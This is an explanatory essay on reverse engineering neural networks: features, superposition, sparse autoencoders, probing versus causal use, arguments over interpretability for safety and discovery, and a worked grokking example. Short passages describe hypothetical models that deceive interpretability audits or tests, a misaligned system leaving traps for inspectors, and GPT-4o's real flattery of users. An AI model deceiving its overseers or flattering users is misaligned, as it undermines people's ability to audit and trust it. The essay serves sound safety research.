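# Reverse engineering neural networks for safety, control and scientific discovery

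## What it means to reverse engineer a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure starts these numbers at random values, compares the network's output with the desired output on one example after another, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose the procedure and the data but do not set the numbers themselves, so they have to find out afterwards how the trained network gets from an input to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability, or reverse engineering a trained network, means studying its internal parts and computations to explain what it does.

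A network's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Each layer of the network computes new activations from those of the layer before. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation per input position (in a language model, a position is a piece of text about as long as a word). For example, if a neuron has two incoming weights, 2 and −1, and the previous layer supplies the values 3 and 4, the neuron computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. If the previous layer supplies 1 and 4, the sum is −2, and a common rule called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, turns it into 0.

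Most current language models are transformers, a design that keeps a running list of activations at each position in the text. Attention heads copy information from other positions into that list, and blocks of neurons then transform the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the list, so the list after any layer equals the initial encoding of the word plus everything that earlier components have added. Each component's contribution is therefore a separate term in a sum, which makes the model easier to take apart.

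### Why having every number is not enough

Anyone with a copy of a neural network's weights can compute every activation exactly for any input. In 2022 Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared this to having a compiled computer program. A compiler turns source code with named variables into binary instructions that a machine can run but a person can barely read. In Olah's comparison, the weights correspond to the binary, the activations to the program's memory while it runs, and a neuron or a direction in the space of activations to a variable. A reader can't understand an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Someone reverse engineering a binary therefore has to work out which stretches of memory belong together and what each one holds, and someone reverse engineering a network has to do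 the same for its activations.

Successfully reverse engineering a network gives a description of its behaviour that covers even inputs nobody has tried. A function of just 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, far too many to test, but a page of readable code could describe its behaviour on all of them. The size of the largest models, which have hundreds of billions of weights, is less of an obstacle than it seems, because operating systems are also huge and people eventually understand them.

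The comparison with compiled programs understates the difficulty of interpreting a network in one respect. A compiled program began as source code written by people who thought in variables, and its memory layout tends to be tidy because processors work on whole bytes. A network never had any source code to recover. Researchers have to test whether its activations break up into pieces that a person can understand separately, and Olah thinks that reverse engineering networks probably depends on whether they do.

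*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the search for such pieces back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern across many units. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman followed the activations of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus showed in 2014 that the early layers of an image classifier respond to edges and the deeper layers to more complex patterns. By 2016 other groups had found single neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In 2020 Olah and colleagues generalised from such findings in their Circuits programme, claiming that networks consist of understandable features connected by understandable algorithms.

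### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's state, that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French. Many features seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, such as two parts neuron 5 to one part neuron 80, and the strength of the feature is how far the point lies along that direction.

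The exact definition of a feature is unsettled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat" and "cat plus car" would both qualify. They also considered counting only properties that humans understand. That would exclude a chemical structure that the protein-folding network AlphaFold might rely on but no chemist had described. Someone hoping to learn science from a network would want to find such a structure. They leaned towards defining a feature as any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

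A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. For example, researchers have found a group of attention heads in a language model that identifies the indirect object of a clause.

Reverse engineering a network would be much easier if each feature had its own neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

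*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to show how this could work with three features in two dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), so the three arrows are 120 degrees apart. The layer stores a colour as the sum of the three arrows, each multiplied by the amount of its colour. To read back one of the amounts, we multiply the stored point by that colour's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and add the results. Pure red gives a reading of 1 for red, but also −0.5 for green and −0.5 for blue, because the arrows are not perpendicular. These false readings are called interference. Here ReLU removes them because they are negative.

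| Colour stored (red, green, blue) | Point in two dimensions | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Yellow (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| White (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Dark red (0.33, 0, 0) | (0.33, 0) | 0.33, −0.17, −0.17 | 0.33, 0, 0 |
| Salmon (1, 0.67, 0.67) | (0.33, 0) | 0.33, −0.17, −0.17 | 0.33, 0, 0 |

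The readings recover a single colour perfectly. With two equal colours, they identify the right pair but at half strength. With all three in equal amounts, the arrows cancel, so white lands on the same point as black and no method of reading could distinguish them. Dark red and salmon also share a point. The scheme therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning rarely active at the same time. If each colour appears in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in fewer than 1 per cent of inputs, but if each appears in half of the inputs, that share rises to half.

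Elhage and colleagues tested whether training alone produces such arrangements by training very small networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon. A wide layer has room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

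They also wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition in large language models remains a disputed hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons make both neurons polysemantic, even though there are no more features than neurons and the features don't overlap.

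### Decomposing, describing, validating

To reverse engineer a network, researchers usually decompose it into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description by testing its predictions. A full description covers both what activates a part and how its activity affects later parts of the network. Researchers can also validate the method as a whole by planting a known mechanism in a network and checking whether the method recovers it.

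For decomposition, neurons are the obvious parts to try, and polysemantic neurons are the reason to look for others. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a few active features out of a large dictionary. It takes a list of activations h from one place in the model and computes a longer list z, often four to eight times as long, in which most entries are zero. It then rebuilds h as Dz, where the dictionary D holds one direction for each entry of z. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise the following quantity, averaged over activations from a large body of text:

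loss = ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values in z multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The colour example shows why the penalty is needed. An autoencoder whose dictionary held the three arrows could rebuild the point (1, 0) as one unit of red, or as two units of red plus one each of green and blue. Both reconstructions are exact, but the entries of z sum to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so training favours the first.

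Penalizing the number of nonzero entries would be more direct, but small adjustments almost never change that number, so it can't guide training. The substitute penalty also shrinks the entries that should stay large. For pure red the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder assigns 0.9 to a feature that is fully present. Barez and colleagues describe several variants that avoid this shrinkage, including one that keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. Researchers also usually fix the length of every dictionary direction at one. Otherwise training could shrink z and stretch D to match, which would lower the penalty without making z any sparser.

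The dictionary's entries have no labels, so researchers, or increasingly other language models, describe each one based on the passages where it is most active. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score well even when its entries don't match the network's own features. For example, it may split one feature into several. SAEs have also performed worse than hoped in some practical tests.

A probe is a simple classifier, typically a weighted sum of the network's activations, trained on labelled examples to detect one property that the researcher chose in advance. A flexible enough classifier can succeed by memorising, so careful researchers also train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and compare the two scores.

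Neither tool changes the model, so researchers validate their findings by intervening on its internals. In ablation, they remove or zero an internal component and see how the output changes. To remove a single direction w from the activations h, they subtract the part of h that lies along w, leaving h − (h·w / w·w)w. In steering, they add or subtract a multiple of a direction to change the model's behaviour, giving h + αw, where α can be positive or negative. In activation patching, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output moves towards the first input's answer.

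### Present, used, understood

These tools support claims of different strength. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three: that the activations contain certain information, that the model uses it, and that its role in the computation is known.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this difference in models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could recover three things from the models' activations: how deeply nested the current position is, how far apart positions lie in the nesting structure, and which open bracket is due to close next. Ablating the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention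 link to the bracket due to close next made performance collapse.

Ordinary ways of building a network can leave it with information it does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing, and it did about equally well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from the ready-made word encodings the networks started with, since accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 per cent when these were replaced with random ones.

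A weak probe result also doesn't prove that the probed activations are irrelevant to a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found middle-layer activations that influenced the answer even though a probe could read the count from them only poorly.

Researchers usually test whether a network uses a component by intervening on it, but the results can be hard to interpret. When they ablate attention heads, later components can partly compensate, so a small effect may mean only that the network has a backup. A large effect can also mislead. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region stops the song at once because it disturbs circuits downstream. Permanent damage to the same region also causes a deficit, but the birds recover.

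To establish a part's role, a researcher has to say what operation it performs, predict which quantities an intervention should change and which should stay the same, and then run the test. Shi and colleagues similarly require any account of a mechanism to correctly predict the results of interventions that were not used to build it. In the bracket models, for example, attention might fetch the type of the open bracket, and later layers might turn it into the matching closing bracket. If so, changing the type from round to square at that point alone should change the predicted closing bracket from round to square and leave the other predictions the same.

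## The argument for safety and for discovery

Taking a network apart is slow, and the argument for doing it depends on what people could do with the result. Evan Hubinger (2019) gave an early statement of that argument in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Hubinger wrote the piece after long exchanges with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Olah called it "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

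Olah ranked auditing highest among the uses of interpretability. Developers would inspect what a model had learned before releasing it, and if they found a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they would discard the model and train another. Olah's team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out what the first one changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger said such audits help only if the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

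Olah also hoped that if machine learning researchers understood why a model worked, they could design the next one deliberately and foresee more of its failures. Today they mostly try many variations and keep whichever scores best, which Olah compared to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have only seen bridges built that way may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one.

Another use was feedback on process, in which training would reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. The danger is that training then favours internal workings that only look right to whoever inspects them.

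Microscope AI, a term Olah credits to Nick Cammarata, came last. People would train a model to predict data, study its internals to learn about the world, and act on that knowledge themselves. Olah's example was Google Translate, which people normally use for its translations. With microscope AI, they would instead study the linguistic knowledge stored inside it.

### The abstraction curve

All of these uses depend on people being able to understand large models. Olah expected the code recovered from a network to be readable and faithful to the network, though it might be as long as an operating system's.

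Olah also sketched a curve of how easy models are to understand as they become more capable. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy because anyone can read their coefficients. Somewhat stronger models are harder, which he thought was because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. With more capacity the concepts become crisper, so the curve rises again until models reach roughly human performance. Beyond that, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien, causing the curve to fall.

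The evidence for the rising stretch was thin. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, objected that a classifier's concepts can resemble human ones even when nobody knows how the network constructs them. He added that simple concepts can still be hard to recover. People easily understand many of each other's concepts, but neuroscientists can't identify them from the brain's wiring.

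In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, however, Dario Amodei (2025) recalls that when Anthropic, the AI company he runs, first examined language models, most neurons represented an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The curve may still hold for features found by other means, but it would then partly measure the quality of the tools used to find them.

As for the falling stretch, a commenter asked where Olah would place AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. Olah could only speculate, but he expected it to contain abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped that people could learn them with effort. Studying ordinary image models had already taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. Hubinger suspected that the fall only reflects the limits of an unaided human, and that a person working with AI assistants might get further.

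A model whose concepts are all familiar is best for an auditor, but someone who wants to learn from a model needs unfamiliar concepts that are still learnable. The argument for discovery therefore works only if this curve slopes gently past human level.

### Why tests are not enough

In *Interpretability*, a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah divided safety problems into known and unknown ones. Developers can write a test for a problem they have thought of. He wanted reverse engineering so that auditors could also catch the problems nobody had anticipated. The reasoning runs as follows:

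1. People will use a model in situations that its developers did not test.
2. Good results on a finite set of tests are compatible with bad behaviour in an untested situation.
3. The same weights produce the model's behaviour in tested and untested situations.
4. Researchers can find the mechanisms in those weights and describe them correctly.
5. Researchers can therefore predict some behaviour that no test has revealed, and correct it.

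Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, rely on the second premise when they point out that finite evaluations cannot cover new situations. A clean test record can also be weak evidence when failures are rare. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million. It has about a 99 per cent chance of passing all of 10,000 randomly chosen tests, and developers would need about three million tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Over a billion uses, the model would misbehave about 1,000 times. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use, an assumption that fails in new situations.

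In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook use CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to illustrate why it helps to know a mechanism. Sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict how a label will affect objects that nobody has tested.

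Tests are weakest when the suspected problem is deception. Amodei compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but a deceptive model would give reassuring answers, as an honest one would.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, and a stronger conclusion requires more of it to be true.

### Claiming that a harmful mechanism is absent

The most ambitious conclusion would be that a model contains no mechanism for deliberate misbehaviour. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) calls this a "north star" for his research and gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim he would like to support. Such a claim must hold even for the worst possible input, whereas machine learning usually measures average performance over a known range of inputs. Olah would limit the claim to deliberate failures, so a model that repeats a common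 misconception without lying would not violate it. He admits that it is very unclear how to define this distinction formally.

Sharkey and colleagues note that to make a claim of this kind, researchers must both decompose the network and describe its parts. The decomposition has to be complete, because any missing part could contain a harmful mechanism. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On that estimate, Anthropic had found at most 3 per cent of the model's features.

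The descriptions also have to be correct for inputs nobody has examined. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron. The pattern vanished when they used sentences from a different dataset.

Even a complete and correct list of a model's features would not show whether the model deceives its user, because any model that can follow a detective novel has to represent deception. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the deception features never influence what the model tells its user, which is a claim about circuits.

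Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a faithful description. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, proposed that a readable version of a network is faithful if it can replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. That is a sensible working test, but because accuracy is an average, a replacement could match the original's accuracy and still leave out a mechanism that operates on one input in a million.

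Olah himself calls the route from a complete set of features to claims about all of a network's behaviour "vague" and "highly speculative". Except for very small networks, formal proofs are even further off.

In an essay published in April 2025, Amodei sets a lower bar. He argues that many of the risks of AI stem from its opacity, since developers who cannot see inside a model struggle to predict harmful behaviour, rule it out or show sceptics that the danger exists. He wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, correct any problems with further training and scan again. Such a scan could be valuable even if it could not prove that a model was free of these problems.

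He said he would bet strongly on reaching this point within five to ten years, and that Anthropic's goal was to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. These forecasts came from the head of a company that was investing heavily in the method. He also worried that this timeline might be too slow, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

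### What a better-than-human model might teach

The argument for discovery is that if a model predicts or plays better than the best experts, it must be using some regularity that they don't use. When a model outperforms human tools, Sharkey and colleagues take it as a sign that the model contains knowledge people lack. Researchers who found the regularity inside the model might be able to explain it in human terms. Amodei mentions models that predict DNA and protein sequences well but give biologists little insight, and he thinks interpretability could provide some.

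This reasoning has premises that its proponents often leave unstated. One is that the regularity a model has learned is real rather than an artifact of how the data were collected. A model that detects a disease from X-rays might rely on traces of which hospital took the picture, and researchers who reverse engineered it perfectly would then learn about the hospitals rather than the disease.

People also have to be able to isolate the regularity. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption as the Explanatory View Hypothesis, that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. But a model could beat experts by adding up thousands of weak cues, each already known or too slight to matter alone, and then there would be no single new idea to extract.

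People also have to be able to understand what they find. The AI Frontiers article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved "ages ago". His point applies most strongly to perception, and less clearly to fields where nobody has looked for the right rule or where the rule is simple once someone points it out.

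Filan proposed Go as a test. When he reviewed Hubinger's post, players had been able to use free programs stronger than AlphaGo for a couple of years. They had changed their opening play in the corners after watching the programs play, and they reviewed their own games using the programs' estimated chances of winning. As far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from the programs' internals, or even knew whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, which would have been unusually easy to check for. Filan could not tell whether this was for lack of trying. His example implies that, to support the argument for discovery, studying a model's internals has to teach people something they could not learn more easily from its outputs.

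### Microscopes instead of agents

Olah also valued microscope AI as a safer way to use powerful models. An agent acts in the world, so the people who build it have to worry about what it will do. A microscope doesn't need to act, because people use it by looking inside it. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Hubinger's post, argued more specifically that a robot has to model the consequences of its movements to vacuum a floor, but an AI that only represents the world doesn't need to model the consequences of its own outputs. If it doesn't, it cannot choose outputs to manipulate the people who read them.

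The objection is that someone has to train the microscope first. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that a microscope differs from other models in how people use it after training, which offers no protection during training. Byrnes agreed that the question was open. He half-jokingly imagined training the model on encrypted data in an underground bunker, cutting the power and then digging it out for inspection. Even so, he wrote, an ambitious and misaligned system might have left traps on its hard drive for the inspectors. Training it on abstract games, with no information about the world, might be safer, but then it could not help anyone understand Alzheimer's disease. Hubinger thought training models to predict data seemed much safer than training them to earn rewards by acting, though it still raised concerns.

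Competition is a more practical obstacle. Olah agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, so he was mostly betting on the other uses. Hubinger thought developers might manage with microscopes for some time if the leading group had good tools and a long lead.

### Engineering or reverse engineering

Some critics accept that people need to understand AI systems but doubt that taking apart trained networks is the way to do it. In *Cars and Elephants*, David Krueger (2022) compares two ways of getting a safe vehicle: repairing a broken car, or tinkering with a healthy elephant until it behaves predictably. The elephant stands for trained networks, and the car for systems that work less well but are built from understandable parts, such as explicit rules and probabilistic programs.

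Krueger's argument depends on how tractable interpretability is. He calls it strongly tractable if people can build interpretable AGI-level systems without losing too much performance. In that case, he argues, simple principles must underlie intelligent behaviour, and he asks why it would be easier to extract them from a network than to build them in from the start. If no such principles exist, he doesn't expect reverse engineering to produce safe and competitive systems. He offers this as a "handwavy" analogy and accepts that interpretability could still be useful as an extra way to detect danger.

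Lawrence Chan replied that nobody knew how to build by hand a system that did many of the things GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do. John Wentworth similarly argued that people should study neural networks to learn the principles they would need to build such systems themselves. Krueger answered that this makes interpretability harder, because people would also have to use its tools to learn those principles.

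It may also be easier to recognise a good design than to invent one, which would favour reverse engineering. In a follow-up to *Cars and Elephants*, Krueger grants that there may be such an argument, but it assumes that researchers can reliably tell correct interpretations from wrong ones. He concludes that competitiveness favours reverse engineering, safety favours engineering, and researchers can work from both ends.

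Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought Krueger's standard was too high. He argued that researchers could get some evidence about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger suspected that they probably did need to know this. Chan hoped that partial understanding could at least put bounds on a model's behaviour, and Scott Emmons asked how anyone could guarantee such bounds when the part they did not understand might break them. Emmons's question is a reason to doubt guarantees, but not Greenblatt's claim, because evidence can be useful without being conclusive. Neel Nanda, who also replied to Krueger, later argued for narrower aims like Greenblatt's.

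### Systems that can only be run

*The limited upside of interpretability* raises a deeper doubt, that advanced AI agents may be computationally irreducible. No simplified model can predict the future state of such a system, so the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists can't do the same for an ecosystem after a new species invades. The essay argues that an advanced AI agent interacting with its environment is plausibly more like the ecosystem, so knowing its circuits would not let us predict its behavior without running it. It concedes that coarse models can make robust predictions within limits, just as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

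Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to this kind of pessimism by arguing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This argument works well for a network processing one input, but less well for an agent that reads web pages, writes notes and acts on them later, because much of what determines the agent's behaviour is outside the network. Krueger had already raised this difficulty.

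Still, a safety claim rarely requires predicting everything a system will do. A bank can't predict what any customer will do tomorrow, but it can be sure that its software never transfers money without a password, because every transfer passes through one check in the code. Researchers have to find out case by case whether trained networks contain checks like that, and irreducibility in general doesn't settle the question.

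The AI Frontiers article also argues that the weights of a large model fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out rare cases, which are often where the danger lies. Olah never promised a short explanation, but someone would have to read a long one. In 2023 he hoped that features come in families, so that one description could cover many of them. Image models, for example, repeat the same detector for many orientations. Describing families would reduce the reading, but the descriptions could still miss exceptions. Olah also considered having other AI systems do the reading, but people would then have to trust those systems.

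### Faster progress as a cost

If understanding neural networks helps people design better models, it may also bring dangerous ones sooner. Hubinger conceded that it probably does. Olah replied that this harm would come with a benefit. If deliberate design turns out to beat automated trial and error, AI will advance faster, but researchers will also be building systems they understand. If it doesn't, interpretability won't speed up AI progress, and auditing will still be useful.

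A commenter, Raemon, described a case between the two, in which partial understanding is enough to build a powerful system but not a safe one. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought this worry needed too many assumptions. He argued that in most of engineering, people make things do what they want by understanding how they work, so the direct effect of more understanding is safer systems. He gave less weight to indirect effects, such as a possible dangerous middle stage, but allowed that his view would be less reliable if AI abilities jumped suddenly.

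Byrnes suggested distinguishing between understanding a particular trained model, which mainly helps safety, and understanding why a training method works, which mainly helps performance. Olah doubted that the two would stay separate. His team had found a cluster of neurons for three-dimensional shape in InceptionV1 and concluded that adding neurons there might improve the model. Someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. Olah took this to mean that interpretability was a long way from speeding up the field, and said he would be more cautious if it already were.

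By August 2025 Potts could list several improvements he credited to interpretability, including a record-setting image classifier and better alternatives to the transformer, but he wrote that he still had no success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knew, no analysis of the model's internals had detected it beforehand or helped fix it.

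## A small network that does modular addition

Much of the dispute over interpretability is about whether researchers can find the mechanisms in a trained network and describe them correctly. The standard example of success is a transformer with about 227,000 weights, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to do modular addition and worked out the method it had learned.

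Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because a clock face discards multiples of 12. The network does the same with 113 in place of 12, so the right answer for 100 and 50 is 37. It has a single layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so the network starts with no information that 5 comes after 4. It scores each of the 113 possible answers and chooses the one with the highest score.

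### Grokking

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the others, so it had memorised the answers. But after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

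Grokking in these networks depends on weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training and so favours solutions with small weights. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks memorised the training questions but never learned to answer unseen ones. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training data, the delay disappeared and the errors on seen and unseen questions fell together.

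### The algorithm in the weights

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Each number is therefore k places further round the circle than the one before, so at frequency 14 it is 14 places further round.

The network represents each input by the cosine and sine of its angle. Its attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs in accordance with two identities from school trigonometry:

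cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A third identity gives the score of each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For each candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the output weights can store them and the last step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a+b−c is a multiple of 113, which happens only for the right answer. The network computes this score at several frequencies and adds up the results.

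The method is easy to follow by hand with modulus 7, a = 3 and b = 5, where the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, each step round the circle is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. So 3 is at 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The first two identities give 0.62 for the cosine of the sum and 0.78 for the sine. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1. The table gives every candidate's score at each of the three frequencies available for modulus 7.

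| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers, 0 and 2, score 0.62. With all three, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. The margin widens because changing the frequency rearranges the answers around the circle. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, but a wrong answer that is close to it at one frequency is far from it at another. The wrong answers all score exactly −0.5 because the cosines of seven evenly spaced points on a circle add up to zero. The point at angle zero contributes 1, so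 the other six add up to −1. Those six form three mirror-image pairs with equal cosines, and each wrong answer's three scores come from one point in each pair, so they add up to half of −1.

For modulus 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores 0.998. The trained network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

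A network needs only a few frequencies because the number required grows slowly with the modulus. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves a formula for how many randomly chosen frequencies give a certain margin between the correct answer and every wrong one, with a certain probability. For modulus 113, four frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a margin above 0.4. Squaring the modulus to 12,769 only doubles the number required, to eight.

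### How they checked it

Nanda and colleagues found the first clue in the embedding, the table of weights that turns each input number into activations. They applied a Fourier transform to it, which splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of these.

The weights that turn neuron activations into scores read almost entirely from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the activations. A formula with five adjustable numbers, one per frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores.

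These matches show that the right quantities are present. To find out whether the network uses them, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the scores. Removing any one of the five sharply increased the error, and removing any other frequency did not increase it. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70 per cent, so what their explanation left out was mostly noise that made the network slightly worse. When they erased the ten directions from the neurons' output, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

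### Seeing the mechanism form

Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to define two measures of how much of it was present at earlier stages of training. The restricted loss is the network's error when only the five frequencies remain in its scores. It falls as the circuit becomes able to answer questions on its own. The excluded loss is the error on the training questions when those five frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

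For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary error on both seen and unseen questions stayed flat. The circuit was forming, but the memorised answers still interfered with it. From pass 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised solution. The network started answering unseen questions correctly only then, so the improvement looked sudden even though the circuit had been forming for thousands of passes.

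A developer who had tested only the network's answers would have had no reason to expect the jump. This is an advantage for interpretability, but a limited one, because calculating either measure requires knowing the five frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues got those from the finished network. They also acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come.

Later theory partly explains what happens earlier in training. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed simpler networks without attention and proved that frequencies compete inside each neuron. The frequency that starts with the largest magnitude and the best match between the neuron's incoming and outgoing waves wins, so the random starting weights largely determine which frequencies the network learns. The paper also divides grokking differently, into memorisation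 followed by two stages of generalisation.

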